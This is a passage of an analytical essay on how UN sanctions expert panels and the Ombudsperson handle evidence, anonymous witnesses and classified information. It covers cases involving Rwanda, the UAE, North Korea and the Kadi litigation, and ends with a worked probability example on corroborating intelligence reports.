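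The panel named about 160 people, companies and states, and 58 responded. It met some of the parties in Nairobi and then sorted the cases into five groups: resolved, provisionally resolved, referred to the national offices that handle complaints under the business guidelines, referred to governments, and unanswered. It took the resolved cases off its lists, in some instances after a company agreed to be more open about its business, but said that doing so did not invalidate its earlier findings. A company could therefore get its name removed without anyone deciding whether the original accusation was true.

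The panel's chairman said its aim "was not to blame or condemn" anyone but to show how the trade in resources fuelled the war. The panel said it had no judicial powers, relied on information people gave voluntarily, and identified only parties that appeared to have a case to answer. The Council took a similar view and urged states to investigate for themselves, in court where appropriate.

Ricart does not think this settles the matter. Panels decide both what happened and whether someone broke a rule, and publication can damage a reputation whatever the committee does next. She argues that being named is comparable to a criminal charge. She says people and companies should at least get a hearing before a measure that harms them, and an effective remedy from an impartial body afterwards.

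Ricart also points out that a panel's findings can be used as evidence in court. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for looting in Congo, and described the panel's reports and those of a Ugandan judicial inquiry as "sufficient and convincing evidence". She complains that the court did not seriously examine how the panel had worked. But the judges also had the Ugandan inquiry's findings, and they were ruling on Uganda's responsibility, not on the guilt of the companies the panel had named.

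Her argument for a hearing is stronger than her comparison with a criminal charge. A panel cannot freeze a bank account, and the committee that can decides by consensus. Panels also cannot compel witnesses, so they could report much less if they had to prove every accusation to the criminal standard. They can usually offer a chance to reply before publication without much difficulty, and the Yemen panel now treats this as normal. But the panel decides when to make an exception, and replies go to the same experts who made the accusation. The Ombudsperson, who reviews requests for removal from a sanctions list, cannot help a person who is named but never listed.

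Panels still face complaints about their sources. In 2026, the Libya panel reported that two powerful figures had used their control over the National Oil Corporation, the state oil company, to enable illicit exports. According to Al-Marsad's *NOC Says Security Council Report Contains Data and Methodological Shortcomings*, the company replied that part of the report did not seem to rest on a complete review of official sources and said it was preparing a documented response.

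### What states asked for in 2014

States raised similar concerns during the High Level Review of United Nations Sanctions, which held workshops in New York in 2014. According to the review's *Compendium*, one of its working groups invited 57 states from outside its membership to contribute, and 32 did so. States were particularly worried about the objectivity of panel reports and the evidence behind them. They wanted panels to consult them before publishing and to give them a way to correct the record afterwards. They also asked for public guidelines, including on how panels handle confidential information, and for clarity about when experts could visit or question their security institutions.

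Some of the experts told the review that clear, public methods would make states feel safer and therefore more willing to share information. Others warned that a single set of procedures would make panels less agile and could threaten their independence, since they work under different mandates and in different conditions. This is a reasonable objection to uniform rules on collecting evidence, because a panel that cannot enter Goma cannot work like one that can inspect a ship in port. But it does not justify different standards of proof, or one panel having a detailed procedure for replies while another has none.

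The *Compendium* recommended that panels build on the 2006 document and consult bodies such as the Ombudsperson's office to develop common standards of evidence and investigation. It also proposed training in protecting informants and a standard procedure for discussing reports with states while the experts were still writing them. In 2025 the Yemen and Congo panels still cited the 2006 document as the basis for their methods.

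## How accused states contest panel findings

A government that a UN panel accuses of breaking sanctions usually has no court where it can clear its name. Ricart notes that after the panel on Angola's UNITA rebels accused several governments in 2000, the Security Council welcomed the panel's report and took note of the governments' replies, but did not assess the evidence itself. Accused states therefore argue their case in public and among the Council's members. They dispute the facts and attack anonymous sources or individual experts. They also try to delay publication or end the panel's mandate, which can succeed even if every finding is correct.

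### Rwanda and the M23 rebels

In the spring of 2012, deserters from the Congolese army formed a rebel group called M23 near the Rwandan border. On 26 June, in an addendum to its interim report, the UN's group of experts on Congo accused Rwanda of recruiting for the rebels, arming them and sending its own troops to fight beside them, in breach of the UN arms embargo. Congo Research Group's *The UN report on Rwandan intervention in the eastern Congo*, which summarizes a leaked copy, adds that the experts accused Rwanda of supporting six other armed groups.

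The experts had interviewed more than 80 former fighters and compared their accounts with those of villagers, politicians, border officials and current and former Rwandan soldiers. They also had photographs, documents and radio conversations that the Congolese army had intercepted. Rwanda answered in a rebuttal dated 27 July, which said the findings had "no value whatsoever". The experts replied point by point in October, in a paper annexed to the UN Group of Experts on the DRC's *Letter dated 12 November 2012 from the Chair of the Security Council* (2012). Several of the factual disputes concerned things that an outsider could check:

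- **A barracks.** Rwanda said nobody could train soldiers at Kanombe, a busy barracks in Kigali. The experts visited and saw parade grounds and woods. Rwandan officers did not let them into the military hospital, where witnesses said the army treated men wounded in Congo.
- **Radio intercepts.** Rwanda said its army used digital radios, so the intercepts were impossible. The experts replied that the Rwandan officers had used the rebels' commercial radios, and that former officers had recognised the code names.
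- **Telephone calls.** Rwanda's defence minister, James Kabarebe, acknowledged numerous calls and meetings with Congolese officers who later joined the rebellion. Rwanda said that most of them either came at Congo's request or followed arrangements that grew out of the two armies' joint operations in 2009. The experts' sources said Kabarebe was giving orders.
- **Ammunition.** The experts had linked 75 mm cannon rounds in a rebel arms cache to Rwanda, because Congo's official stocks contained none. Rwanda said it had destroyed its own rounds in 2008. Officers offered to show the remains, but the experts saw only piles of dismantled rifles. The officers said the rounds were at the bottom.

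The experts' case was weakest on the ammunition. Earlier UN reports had found that a previous rebel movement looted a 75 mm cannon from the Congolese army and later handed six to the government, so the rebels might have had another source. The experts also asked a regional arms control centre what Rwanda had destroyed. The centre's answer did not mention cannon rounds, and the experts treated this as evidence, although the answer covered only small arms and light weapons.

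The addendum sorted its findings against Rwanda into seven categories of violation and said each would stand without one or two of its details. This was sensible, since the case did not depend on any single photograph or document. It also made the addendum harder to refute, because Rwanda could disprove a detail and be told that it did not matter.

Rwanda also said it had no chance to reply. At a half-hour meeting in Kigali on 17 May, the experts had raised the possibility of support from Rwandan territory. On 25 June their coordinator, Steven Hege, briefed Rwanda's foreign minister in New York, and submitted the addendum the next day. One day is too short to check detailed accusations against generals, so the complaint was partly fair. It became less persuasive after the experts spent three days in Kigali in July to hear Rwanda's response. They say Rwanda then refused five times to meet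 them before they finished their final report.

Uganda, which the final report also accused, responded differently. A senior police officer whom the government had chosen to meet the experts acknowledged that some Ugandans were supporting M23. He denied that this was official policy and promised arrests.

### Witnesses whom Rwanda could not question

Rwanda's best argument was that it could not rebut testimony from witnesses it could not identify or interview. Many were former fighters in Congolese custody, and Rwanda said they had every reason to tell their captors what those captors wanted to hear. If a deserter claims that he crossed the border with a Rwandan unit, the government can only deny the story unless it knows his name, which may let it show that he never served in its army.

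The experts said they kept the names secret because Rwandan officials had followed them and questioned their interpreters and contacts. During the July visit, officials mentioned people they suspected of helping the investigation and watched how the experts reacted. These are good reasons for anonymity, but they do not help an accused state test the evidence.

The experts normally required three independent sources for a finding they could not document or observe themselves, and in this investigation they required five before naming an individual. Rwanda still had to trust them that the five were independent. Their final report said that intelligence agents from southern Africa, Europe, Uganda and Burundi had confirmed their findings about Rwanda. Readers cannot tell whether those agents had separate information or had heard the same story, and Uganda had an interest in directing attention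 away from itself.

The experts replied better when they gave Rwanda details it could check in its own files. In a confidential letter of 7 August, they named the commanders and units that they said had taken part in M23's July attacks. Rwanda could have contested these details with deployment records, without knowing the witnesses' names. It apparently obtained the letter and publicly criticised parts of it, but according to the experts it did not refute the details about commanders and units.

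The experts also used Rwandan officials' own statements. Kabarebe told them that his soldiers could not be in Congo because people would recognise them too easily. Villagers had said that they did recognise the soldiers, by their discipline, equipment and accent.

The experts answered the charge that Congo had coached the witnesses by saying that no Congolese officials attended the interviews. They added that until 7 June, Congo had avoided accusing Rwanda in public and had tried to hide witnesses from them. This answer is strong for the early interviews but weaker for the intercepts, which came from an army fighting M23. The experts placed later recordings in the UN archives, which preserved them but gave Rwanda no obvious way to hear them.

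### The attack on the coordinator

Kabarebe told a Belgian journalist that the experts were too young and inexperienced to understand the region. The experts replied that five of the six had served in the previous year's group. Rwandan officials also accused Hege of sympathising with the FDLR, a Rwandan Hutu rebel group in Congo with roots in the forces behind the 1994 genocide. As evidence, they circulated a paper he had written about the group in 2009.

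A coordinator's bias is a legitimate concern because the coordinator helps choose which leads to follow and which witnesses to believe. An accused state that cannot question the witnesses has more reason to examine the person who did. But all six experts signed the final report, and Hege's opinions in 2009 could not explain what Rwandan officers told the group in 2012.

Personal attacks can also affect who does the next investigation. Rwanda won a seat on the Security Council in October 2012, so from January 2013 it sat on the committee that considers candidates for the Congo group.

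### From the fall of Goma to the reports of 2026

The UN was slow to publish both the experts' addendum and their final report in 2012. Members of the sanctions committee had asked the experts to delay the addendum so that Rwanda could respond. Fides' *Controversy for the publication of a UN report* describes a temporary block on the addendum's publication, which led to protests in Kinshasa. The experts submitted their final report in October. AFJN's *UN report on Rwanda's support of M23* reports that the UN released it two days after the rebels captured Goma that November.

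Evidence from Goma supported the experts. According to Bruxelles2's *Rwanda helped the M23 take Goma. A UN report proves it* (2012), military observers from a regional organisation heard mortar fire coming from Rwanda, and several of the dead attackers wore Rwandan uniforms. The observers' accounts were useful because they did not depend on deserters.

The Congolese army and UN troops defeated M23 in 2013, but the rebels took up arms again in late 2021 and recaptured Goma in January 2025. The next month, the Security Council unanimously called on Rwanda's army to stop supporting M23 and leave Congolese territory. The resolution shows that all 15 members accepted the central claim of the Group of Experts' more recent reports, though it does not prove what happened in 2012. Rwanda describes its actions as defensive measures against the FDLR.

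In a mid-2026 report, UN experts found that all parties in eastern Congo had violated the peace terms and committed abuses (Mcmakin, *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo*, 2026). They described M23 and its allies as building a parallel administration (allAfrica, *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026). *UN Reports Growing M23 Force* (2026) puts M23 at roughly 30,000 fighters and says Rwanda rejected the experts' framing, saying they had ignored Congo's links with militias. Rwanda seems to have been wrong on that point, since the same article says the experts accused Congo of continuing to cooperate with a Rwandan rebel faction.

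Outside research has reached similar conclusions about Rwanda, but it is not always fully independent of the UN's work. In *Violence for Sale*, Behalal (2026) treats M23 as an extension of Rwandan influence and treats Congolese coltan, a metal ore, as Rwanda's reward. He thanks Ruben de Koning, apparently the same expert who signed the UN report in 2012, for help with the investigation.

### The Emirates and the war in Sudan

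In January 2024 the UN's Sudan panel said there was credible evidence that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. Its sources in Chad and Darfur described weapons arriving several times a week through an airport at Amdjarass, in eastern Chad. Flight data showed cargo planes travelling there from the UAE. The UAE denied sending arms and said the planes carried humanitarian aid, including supplies for a field hospital.

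Flight data cannot settle that dispute, because it shows where a plane went but not what was on board. The experts seem to have recognised this. In a confidential paper of November 2024, which *The Guardian* later obtained, they described more flights to Chad and signs that crews were trying to avoid detection. Four of the five experts considered this an important trend but thought it did not meet their standard for proving arms transfers. They left the flights out of their 2025 final report, and the UAE presented the report as a vindication, although the omission showed only that the experts could not prove what the planes had carried.

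The panel had a stronger lead in some mortar rounds found in a convoy in Darfur in November 2024. Bulgaria told the panel that it had exported rounds with the same serial numbers to the UAE in 2019. Bulgaria's information did not show who had moved the rounds to Sudan, but the UAE could respond to it by using its own records to say which unit or buyer had received them.

Later evidence concerned people as well as weapons. *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026), a Human Rights Watch investigation, presents evidence that an Abu Dhabi security company hired hundreds of Colombians who went on to fight alongside the RSF. Some were in El Fasher in October 2025, when the RSF captured the city and killed and raped many civilians. A company's contract does not by itself prove a government's involvement, but the UN panel apparently concluded that the UAE was involved. *Leaked UN report 'establishes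 conclusively' that UAE hired Colombian mercenaries* (WardheerNews, 2026), republished from Middle East Eye, attributes that conclusion to the panel's confidential report.

The UAE still denies the accusations, in a reply that PassBlue's *UN Report of Emirates' Role in Sudanese War* (2026) describes as a long denial. Reuters' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026) reports that in September the UAE also rejected the findings of a separate UN fact-finding mission, which said that foreign weapons, fighters and supply networks were sustaining the war. Ata's *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan* reports the UAE's position that it supplied no arms and complied fully with the sanctions.

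Sudan accuses the UAE of trying to suppress the panel's report. In allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), a story from Sudan's state news agency, government adviser Amjad Farid says Council members received the report on 13 July and that Emirati pressure had kept it unpublished since then. Farid works for one side in the war, so his account of the pressure needs independent support. But Britain had called for publication by October, and Middle East Eye was still describing the report as confidential in early November.

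The accusation became public despite the delay, because journalists obtained the report. But the delay made the accusation harder to assess, since readers had extracts without the full evidence. This would also harm an innocent state, which would have to answer quotations in the press without being able to point to the passages that weakened them.

No court has tested the evidence. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice in March 2025, accusing it of complicity in genocide. Two months later, the case was dismissed because the UAE had not accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes.

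The panel's mandate depends on a divided Security Council. In October 2026, *UN extends Sudan sanctions to December* (Boechat, 2026) reported that the United States had dropped a plan to extend the arms embargo from Darfur to all of Sudan. The Council renewed the existing sanctions for only two months and extended the panel's mandate to 11 January 2027. China and Russia wanted to keep the sanctions confined to Darfur, according to *UN Security Council extends arms embargo in Sudan's Darfur* (Massoud, 2026).

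### The end of the North Korea panel

Russia ended the UN's North Korea panel with a veto on 28 March 2024. The eight-member panel had reported for 15 years on North Korea's weapons programmes, smuggling and cybercrime. It had recently begun to examine whether North Korea was selling Russia weapons for the war in Ukraine. UN resolutions forbid North Korea to export arms and other states to buy them, so a finding that the sales had taken place would have implicated Russia as well.

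Thirteen Council members voted to renew the panel and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the experts repeated biased Western information and relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. Russia also wanted the Council to review the sanctions every year. The veto ended the panel's investigations of sanctions breaches but left the sanctions in force.

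The experts still had a month, and three of them went to Ukraine to examine the debris of a missile that had hit Kharkiv on 2 January. They concluded that the missile was a North Korean Hwasong-11 series missile. They could not independently establish who had fired it or from where, although Ukraine's trajectory data pointed to Russian territory. Conflict Armament Research, a private organisation that traces weapons, had separately inspected debris in Kharkiv and also identified a North Korean missile.

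The debris was a good answer to the charge that the panel merely repeated Western intelligence. Other specialists can examine its markings and parts, and the experts were open about what it could not show. But it made no difference to the panel's future, because Russia had already cast its veto.

Russia and North Korea both denied the arms trade between them. In October 2024 a North Korean diplomat also dismissed reports of troops going to Russia as groundless rumours. In April 2025 both governments publicly confirmed that North Korean soldiers had fought in Russia's Kursk region. They did not confirm the earlier arms shipments, but the admission made their denials less credible.

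Most states that dislike a panel do not go as far as Russia did, and only five have a veto. In September 2006 Qatar accused the Sudan panel of having "hastened to hurl allegations" and of treating Sudan's government and the rebels as equals. The record of the UN Security Council's *5543rd meeting* (2006) shows that Qatar then voted with the other 14 members to renew the panel's mandate and said it hoped the experts would reform their methods.

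### The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team

In October 2024, eleven governments announced that they would monitor the North Korea sanctions themselves, through the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The team works outside the UN, so Russia cannot veto it.

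The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team said that in 2024 North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition and at least 100 ballistic missiles, and that more than 11,000 North Korean troops had gone to Russia late that year. In its second report, on cybercrime, in October 2025, the team estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of the year. North Korea called the team a political tool of the West with no right to investigate it.

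The team probably sees more intelligence than the UN panel did, because its members do not have to share their secrets with Russian and Chinese experts. It can also publish without asking a committee that includes states friendly to the accused. But the governments that collect the intelligence also choose what to release and decide what it proves. All eleven are American allies or close partners, and many share intelligence with one another, so a claim they all endorse may be based on a single intercept.

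The UN panel also got much of its information from governments, often the same ones, and Russia's complaint about that had some basis. But Russian and Chinese nationals served on the panel as experts and could challenge its drafts, while the monitoring team's claims don't have to survive such objections. The Council had also asked every state to cooperate with the panel, whereas states outside the monitoring team have no obligation to cooperate with it.

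How far to trust the team therefore depends on the claim. Anyone with satellite images can look for the ships that carried the weapons. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used such images to track dozens of voyages by Russian ships between the two countries. The total of nine million rounds is much harder to check, because such estimates usually depend on assumptions about what the containers held. That figure is best treated as a claim by well-informed governments that are hostile to both accused states.

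### What the ICJ did with panel reports

The ICJ has relied on a panel's findings against a state, but it also had better evidence. In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda*, Congo accused Ugandan troops of looting its gold, diamonds and other resources between 1998 and 2003, citing the reports of the UN panel on the plunder. Uganda attacked the panel's methods and sources, as Rwanda did a decade later.

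Uganda set up its own judicial inquiry, led by David Porter, a British judge. The Porter Commission could summon Ugandan officers and question them under oath. It criticised the UN panel and rejected some of its accusations, but confirmed that senior officers had been involved in looting in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

In its 2005 judgment, the ICJ said it would be cautious about evidence from a single source or prepared specially for the case. It preferred accounts from people with direct knowledge, and gave special attention to admissions against a state's own interest and to testimony that a skilled judge had tested by questioning the witness. The Porter Commission's work met these tests well, and neither side disputed its credibility. The court relied on the commission's work together with the panel's reports when it ruled against Uganda on the looting.

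The court did not accept all of Congo's allegations. In 2001 the panel had come close to accusing Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, of personal responsibility for the plunder. But the judges found no credible evidence that looting was government policy or that Uganda had invaded to get at Congo's resources.

In 2022 the court decided how much Uganda owed Congo. One of the experts it appointed valued the lost resources, relying heavily on the panel's reports and the Porter Commission. The judges found that this material proved substantial losses but not their exact size. Congo had asked for more than $1 billion for its resources, and the court awarded $60 million, as part of a total of $325 million. It awarded nothing for deforestation because Congo had offered no adequate basis for assessing the damage.

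The International Court of Justice could rely on an estimate of the damage because it had already found Uganda responsible in 2005. It has never held a state responsible solely on the evidence of a panel's anonymous witnesses. It did not need to in Uganda's case, because a Ugandan judicial inquiry had questioned named officers.

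## Classified information and the UN sanctions Ombudsperson

Unlike an accused state, a person on the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list who asks to be removed has the case against them examined by an independent official, the Ombudsperson. The Security Council can reject a recommendation to remove someone, but *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2025) reports that it had never done so by January 2025. The Council created the office in December 2009, largely because European judges would not let governments freeze people's money without showing them the grounds.

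### The Kadi judgments

The Council first imposed sanctions on an individual, Osama bin Laden, in 2000. Its list grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001, and every state had to freeze the assets of the people on it and stop them from travelling. Biersteker and van den Herik quote a senior UN official saying "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials had expected the targets to be political figures.

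The sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. Neither disclosed the evidence to him. He sued the EU and lost in 2005, when its lower court held that it had almost no power to review a measure the Security Council had required. On 3 September 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It held that the EU must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a Security Council decision, and that the EU had denied Kadi the chance to defend himself and to have a court properly review the freeze. The court gave the EU three months to correct this.

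The committee then released a short summary of its reasons. The EU passed the summary to Kadi, considered his reply and kept the freeze. The lower court annulled the freeze again in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld the annulment in July 2013.

The 2013 judgment also explained how EU judges should handle secret evidence. If a listed person disputes the reasons for the listing, the EU must support at least one of them with evidence. It cannot withhold evidence from the judges because it is secret. The judges may keep the material from the listed person if disclosure would really harm security, and perhaps give him a summary, but they must then consider how far his inability to answer weakens the evidence. If the EU produces nothing, they decide the case using only what he has already seen. One allegation against Kadi was too vague, and the EU had no evidence for the others, which he had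 rebutted in detail.

The 2008 judgment left European governments with conflicting duties, since the UN Charter required them to freeze assets that their own highest court might order them to release. Biersteker and van den Herik describe fears that these governments would stop enforcing the sanctions and that other countries would follow.

Two remedies that preceded the Ombudsperson had not satisfied the courts. From 2002 a listed person could ask his own government to take up his case with the government that had proposed listing him, but this was useless if his government was unwilling. In December 2006 the Council set up the Focal Point, a UN office that forwarded requests to the committee without judging them. Kadi used the Ombudsperson procedure, and the committee removed him from the list in October 2012, nine months before the last EU judgment in his case.

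### From petition to decision

A person or company petitioning to come off the list needs neither a lawyer nor a special form. United Nations guidance suggests three possible arguments. The petitioner can dispute the facts in the published summary, accept them but deny that they show an association with ISIL or Al-Qaida, or admit a past association and explain how it ended.

The case of Lionel Dumont, a Frenchman, shows how long the process takes. Its dates come from the then Ombudsperson's report in *Lettre datée du 28 mars 2025, adressée à la Présidente* (Malanjum, 2025). The information-gathering stage began when the committee received Dumont's petition on 28 December 2023. In this stage, the Ombudsperson asks committee members, the states that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home state and others for information, with documents if possible, and does his own research. The stage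 normally lasts four months but can last six, as it did for Dumont. The Ombudsperson may shorten it if the states that proposed the listing do not object to removal.

The dialogue with the petitioner comes next, and took four months in Dumont's case. The Ombudsperson tries to interview petitioners in person, because much depends on their credibility and present state of mind. In one recent case, however, Malanjum could not contact the petitioner directly for security reasons, so he spoke to a relative and a lawyer who had filed the petition.

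The Ombudsperson then writes a confidential report with a recommendation. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays on the list. The petitioner cannot appeal but can apply again with new information. Malanjum submitted his report on Dumont on 28 October 2024 and presented it to the committee on 23 December. In two other cases from the same period, the committee confirmed the listing on the day it heard the presentation.

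A recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to reject it or the committee refers the case to the Security Council. The committee must refer the case if any member asks. Before the Council introduced this rule in 2011, removal required the committee's consensus, so any member could block it. Dumont came off the list on 21 February 2025, 60 days after the presentation.

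On 19 March he received a redacted copy of the report. This improved on the practice described by an earlier Ombudsperson, Marchi-Uhel (2017), in *Letter dated 7 August 2017 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President*. Petitioners then got only a summary, which the committee had started cutting to an apparently arbitrary number of pages. A Council resolution in 2017 required the summary to give the main reasons and, if the name stayed on the list, to cover the petitioner's arguments that the Ombudsperson had answered. By October 2024 even a petitioner whose request had failed received a redacted report. But petitioners receive the report after the decision, so responding to it can help them only in a new petition.

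### A test about the present

The Ombudsperson looks for a reasonable and credible basis for the listing in the information available at the time of the review, rather than the information available when the committee first added the name. Someone who sent money to Al-Qaida in 2001 can therefore succeed by showing that he has since broken with it. Someone listed on weak evidence can also stay on the list if better evidence has since appeared.

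Marchi-Uhel traced many of her disagreements with governments to this test. Some governments applied their own domestic standard, some applied none, and others wanted to punish people for what they had done, which is not the purpose of the sanctions.

A single intelligence report can meet this test if the Ombudsperson believes it, so it matters a great deal whether she can see the material behind the report.

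### Which governments share their secrets

The Ombudsperson has two formal agreements with states on access to classified or confidential information, and a larger number of less formal arrangements. The United Nations says they are meant to let an independent person examine the material behind a listing even if she cannot pass it on. The Ombudsperson must obey any confidentiality restrictions the state imposes, so disclosure requires the provider's consent, as it did under the ICTY's Rule 70. An agreement or arrangement does not oblige a government to reveal everything it has on a petitioner, and governments sometimes withhold material.

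| Year | States that joined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Switzerland, Belgium, Austria (formal agreement), United Kingdom, Costa Rica, New Zealand | 6 |
| 2012 | Germany, Australia, Portugal, Liechtenstein, France, Netherlands | 12 |
| 2014 | Finland, Luxembourg, Ireland | 15 |
| 2015 | Denmark, United States | 17 |
| 2016 | Canada | 18 |
| 2017 | Romania (formal agreement) | 19 |
| 2020 | Italy | 20 |
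| 2022 | Iraq | 21 |

According to Malanjum, the total had reached 22 by March 2025. The office's public list names 21. Syria had also said in January 2016 that it was willing to share information case by case.

The American arrangement on access to classified information, dated 13 November 2015, was probably the most valuable, because the United States had proposed many of the early listings. *Letter dated 1 February 2016 from the Ombudsperson addressed to the President* (Marchi-Uhel, 2016) announced it more than five years after the Ombudsperson's office had opened. Romania signed its formal agreement in June 2017, which came into force in December 2018.

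Fifteen of the 21 named states are European. The list does not include any African state, or China or Russia, which are permanent members of the committee. Malanjum sent a model agreement to three governments in Southeast Asia, where he was also trying to make the office better known.

Access can also depend on who holds the post. Some of the early arrangements appeared to have been made personally with the first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost. When Marchi-Uhel succeeded her in 2015, she had to ask the governments concerned to confirm that the arrangements still applied, and one had not formally done so by January 2016.

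Malanjum reported that some governments were willing to share sensitive security information only in person, which ruled out email and video calls. At the time, the UN's shortage of cash was restricting his travel. In one case he had to cancel meetings with officials in a capital and interviews with the petitioner and a character witness. The committee gave him two more months, and he made the trip when money became available.

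### When a state will not share

A government that refuses to share information with the Ombudsperson weakens its own case. Marchi-Uhel wrote that she could base a recommendation only on the information before her, and that it would be improper to speculate about what a state had chosen to withhold. She had to consider governments' opinions seriously but did not have to follow them. Several governments complained when she recommended removing people they wanted to keep on the list. Some of them had sent her no information, and in one case a state's information did not support its position.

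This rule is simpler than the adverse inference that Bosnia wanted the International Court of Justice to draw, because the Ombudsperson does not have to guess what a secret file contains. It also places the disadvantage of secrecy on the government that wants the sanctions to continue.

But the rule does not address withheld information that would help the petitioner. If Norland has one report that incriminates him and another that clears him, it can share the first and withhold the second, and the Ombudsperson may never suspect that the second exists.

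The Ombudsperson sometimes receives confidential information that helps the petitioner, but on condition that she not show it even to the committee. Her report must then omit what may be the main reason for her recommendation. Marchi-Uhel thought this partly explained why governments believed she had ignored their views.

Governments can also bypass the office. In 2017 Marchi-Uhel complained that some governments had learned of her recommendations early and tried to interfere before the committee finished considering them. She also mentioned bilateral negotiations in which states selectively disclosed intelligence. A report that neither she nor the petitioner had seen could influence a committee member.

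### Fewer successful petitions

By 28 March 2025 the office had accepted 112 petitions, and 105 had completed the process. The committee granted 72, removing 67 people and 28 companies or other organisations from the list, and refused 33. It removed another entry on 9 June 2025, according to *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025), a UN press release reposted by Bahamas Customs.

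Petitioners have done much worse in recent years. By August 2017, 57 of 73 completed petitions had succeeded, but only 15 of the 32 completed between then and March 2025 succeeded. The weakest listings from the early 2000s may have been removed first, leaving those with stronger evidence behind them. Outsiders cannot check this because the Ombudsperson's reports remain confidential.

New petitions have also become rare, and the office accepted only one in the six months before Malanjum's March 2025 report. He thought people in some regions did not know the procedure existed. He announced his resignation that month, effective 1 October 2025. His consultant contract depended on the UN's budget, and the UN could no longer guarantee longer-term funding. This is a weak position for an official who has to disappoint powerful governments. The office's mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security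 Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

### Whether a reader can replace disclosure

The best argument for the arrangement is that intelligence services will show one trusted official things they would never show a petitioner. Even the United States, which kept its intercepts from the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal, reached an agreement with the Ombudsperson. She can at least find out when an alarming allegation has no evidence behind it. Unlike a judge who reads a file alone, she also talks at length with the person it concerns and can use what she has read to choose her questions.

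Confidential material may not often decide the outcome. In the six months to January 2016, the committee removed four people from the list and kept three on it. Marchi-Uhel reported that confidential material played a part in two cases, and that in both the petitioner still knew the substance of the case against him.

Having an independent person review confidential evidence is much less useful when only the petitioner could spot the mistake in it. Suppose Norland intercepts a call in which a man promises money to an Al-Qaida cell, and the committee lists a merchant who has the same name as the caller. The Ombudsperson can read the transcript and ask the merchant about his business that month. But if Norland will not let her mention the call, the merchant cannot tell her that the voice is not his or show that he was on a plane at the time.

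In one 2017 case, the petitioner could not reply at all because he was in detention and a state that had proposed his listing refused to let Marchi-Uhel meet him. It gave no reason and did not respond when she suggested a video or telephone call. She met his lawyer and made her recommendation, but told the committee that he had not had the chance to know the case against him and respond. Judges at the International Criminal Court had halted the Lubanga trial when they could not make it fair, but the Ombudsperson still had to submit a report.

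In the 2013 Kadi judgment, the Court of Justice held that judicial review was still necessary despite the Ombudsperson's office, because the UN's procedures, even after the improvements, did not guarantee effective judicial protection. Biersteker and van den Herik agree that the Ombudsperson does not meet the formal requirements, because she cannot make binding decisions. But they argue that she provides an effective remedy in practice, since nobody has overturned her recommendations.

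Their litigation figures give this some support. Seventeen of the 18 court challenges to UN listings before the office opened in 2010 concerned the Al-Qaida list, but there had been no new challenge to that list since 2016. Listed people and the courts may have come to trust the office. Many of the people with the best cases were also no longer on the list, so they had less reason to sue.

Governments have to trust the office too, and a leak in 2017 threatened that trust. A petitioner's home state obtained a confidential report before the committee had finished with it and gave the unredacted text to his lawyer. Marchi-Uhel warned that states might stop sharing information if she could not guarantee secrecy, but she still wanted petitioners, and perhaps the public, to receive redacted reports. By 2025, the states that had taken part in a case were receiving the report immediately after the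 committee did. Malanjum thought this had improved discussion but warned that any further openness should not discourage states from sharing information in future cases.

Most people under UN sanctions cannot apply to the Ombudsperson. In 2024, 520 of the UN's 864 listings were on lists the Ombudsperson does not cover, including several for which panels of experts investigate breaches. All 17 court challenges since 2017 came from people or companies on these lists. One challenger was Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of the former Libyan leader. An EU court annulled the EU's travel restrictions on her in 2021. The UN lifted its own travel ban only in October 2023, after she applied through the Focal Point with the Libyan government's support, and kept her assets frozen.

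Biersteker and van den Herik report that when several Council members discussed the problem in April 2022, there was broad but not universal support for extending the Ombudsperson's mandate to every list. The Council chose a weaker solution in July 2024, giving the Focal Point up to four months to gather information and two months for a dialogue with the petitioner, followed by a confidential report to the committee. The report may set out the main arguments but may not include an explicit recommendation. The new procedure had not started by January 2025.

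## Using secret information as a lead or as evidence

Investigators can follow up a secret report even if it is probably wrong, because they lose little if they find nothing. A body needs to be much more certain before it punishes someone. Simple arithmetic shows how much one unseen report can raise its confidence, and why a second may not raise it further.

### What a second report adds

Suppose Norland tells international inspectors, in confidence, that a neighbouring state has a secret weapons workshop. Before the report arrived, the inspectors put the chance that the workshop existed at 10%, which is called their prior. They also think a source like Norland's reports a workshop 80% of the time when there is one and 20% when there is not. The report is therefore four times as likely if the workshop exists as if it doesn't.

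Out of 1,000 claims like this one, the workshop would exist in 100 cases and not in the other 900. Norland's source would report a workshop in 80 of the 100 true cases and in 180 of the 900 false ones. The inspectors have such a report, so their case is one of those 260, and the workshop exists in 80 of them. The report therefore raises the probability that the workshop exists from 10% to about 31%. The claim is still more likely to be false than true, because false claims outnumbered true ones nine to one to begin with.

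Suppose a second, equally reliable report arrives from an unconnected source. It would turn up in 64 of the 80 remaining true cases and 36 of the 180 false ones, which makes the probability 64%. Multiplying odds gives the same result. The inspectors started at odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report multiplies the first number by four, giving 4 to 9 after the first report and 16 to 9 after the second. A third such report would raise the probability to 88% and a fourth to 97%.

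If the second report comes from an ally that only repeated Norland's intercept, it would appear in all 260 cases where the first one did. It would therefore rule out none of the false cases, and the probability would stay at 31%.

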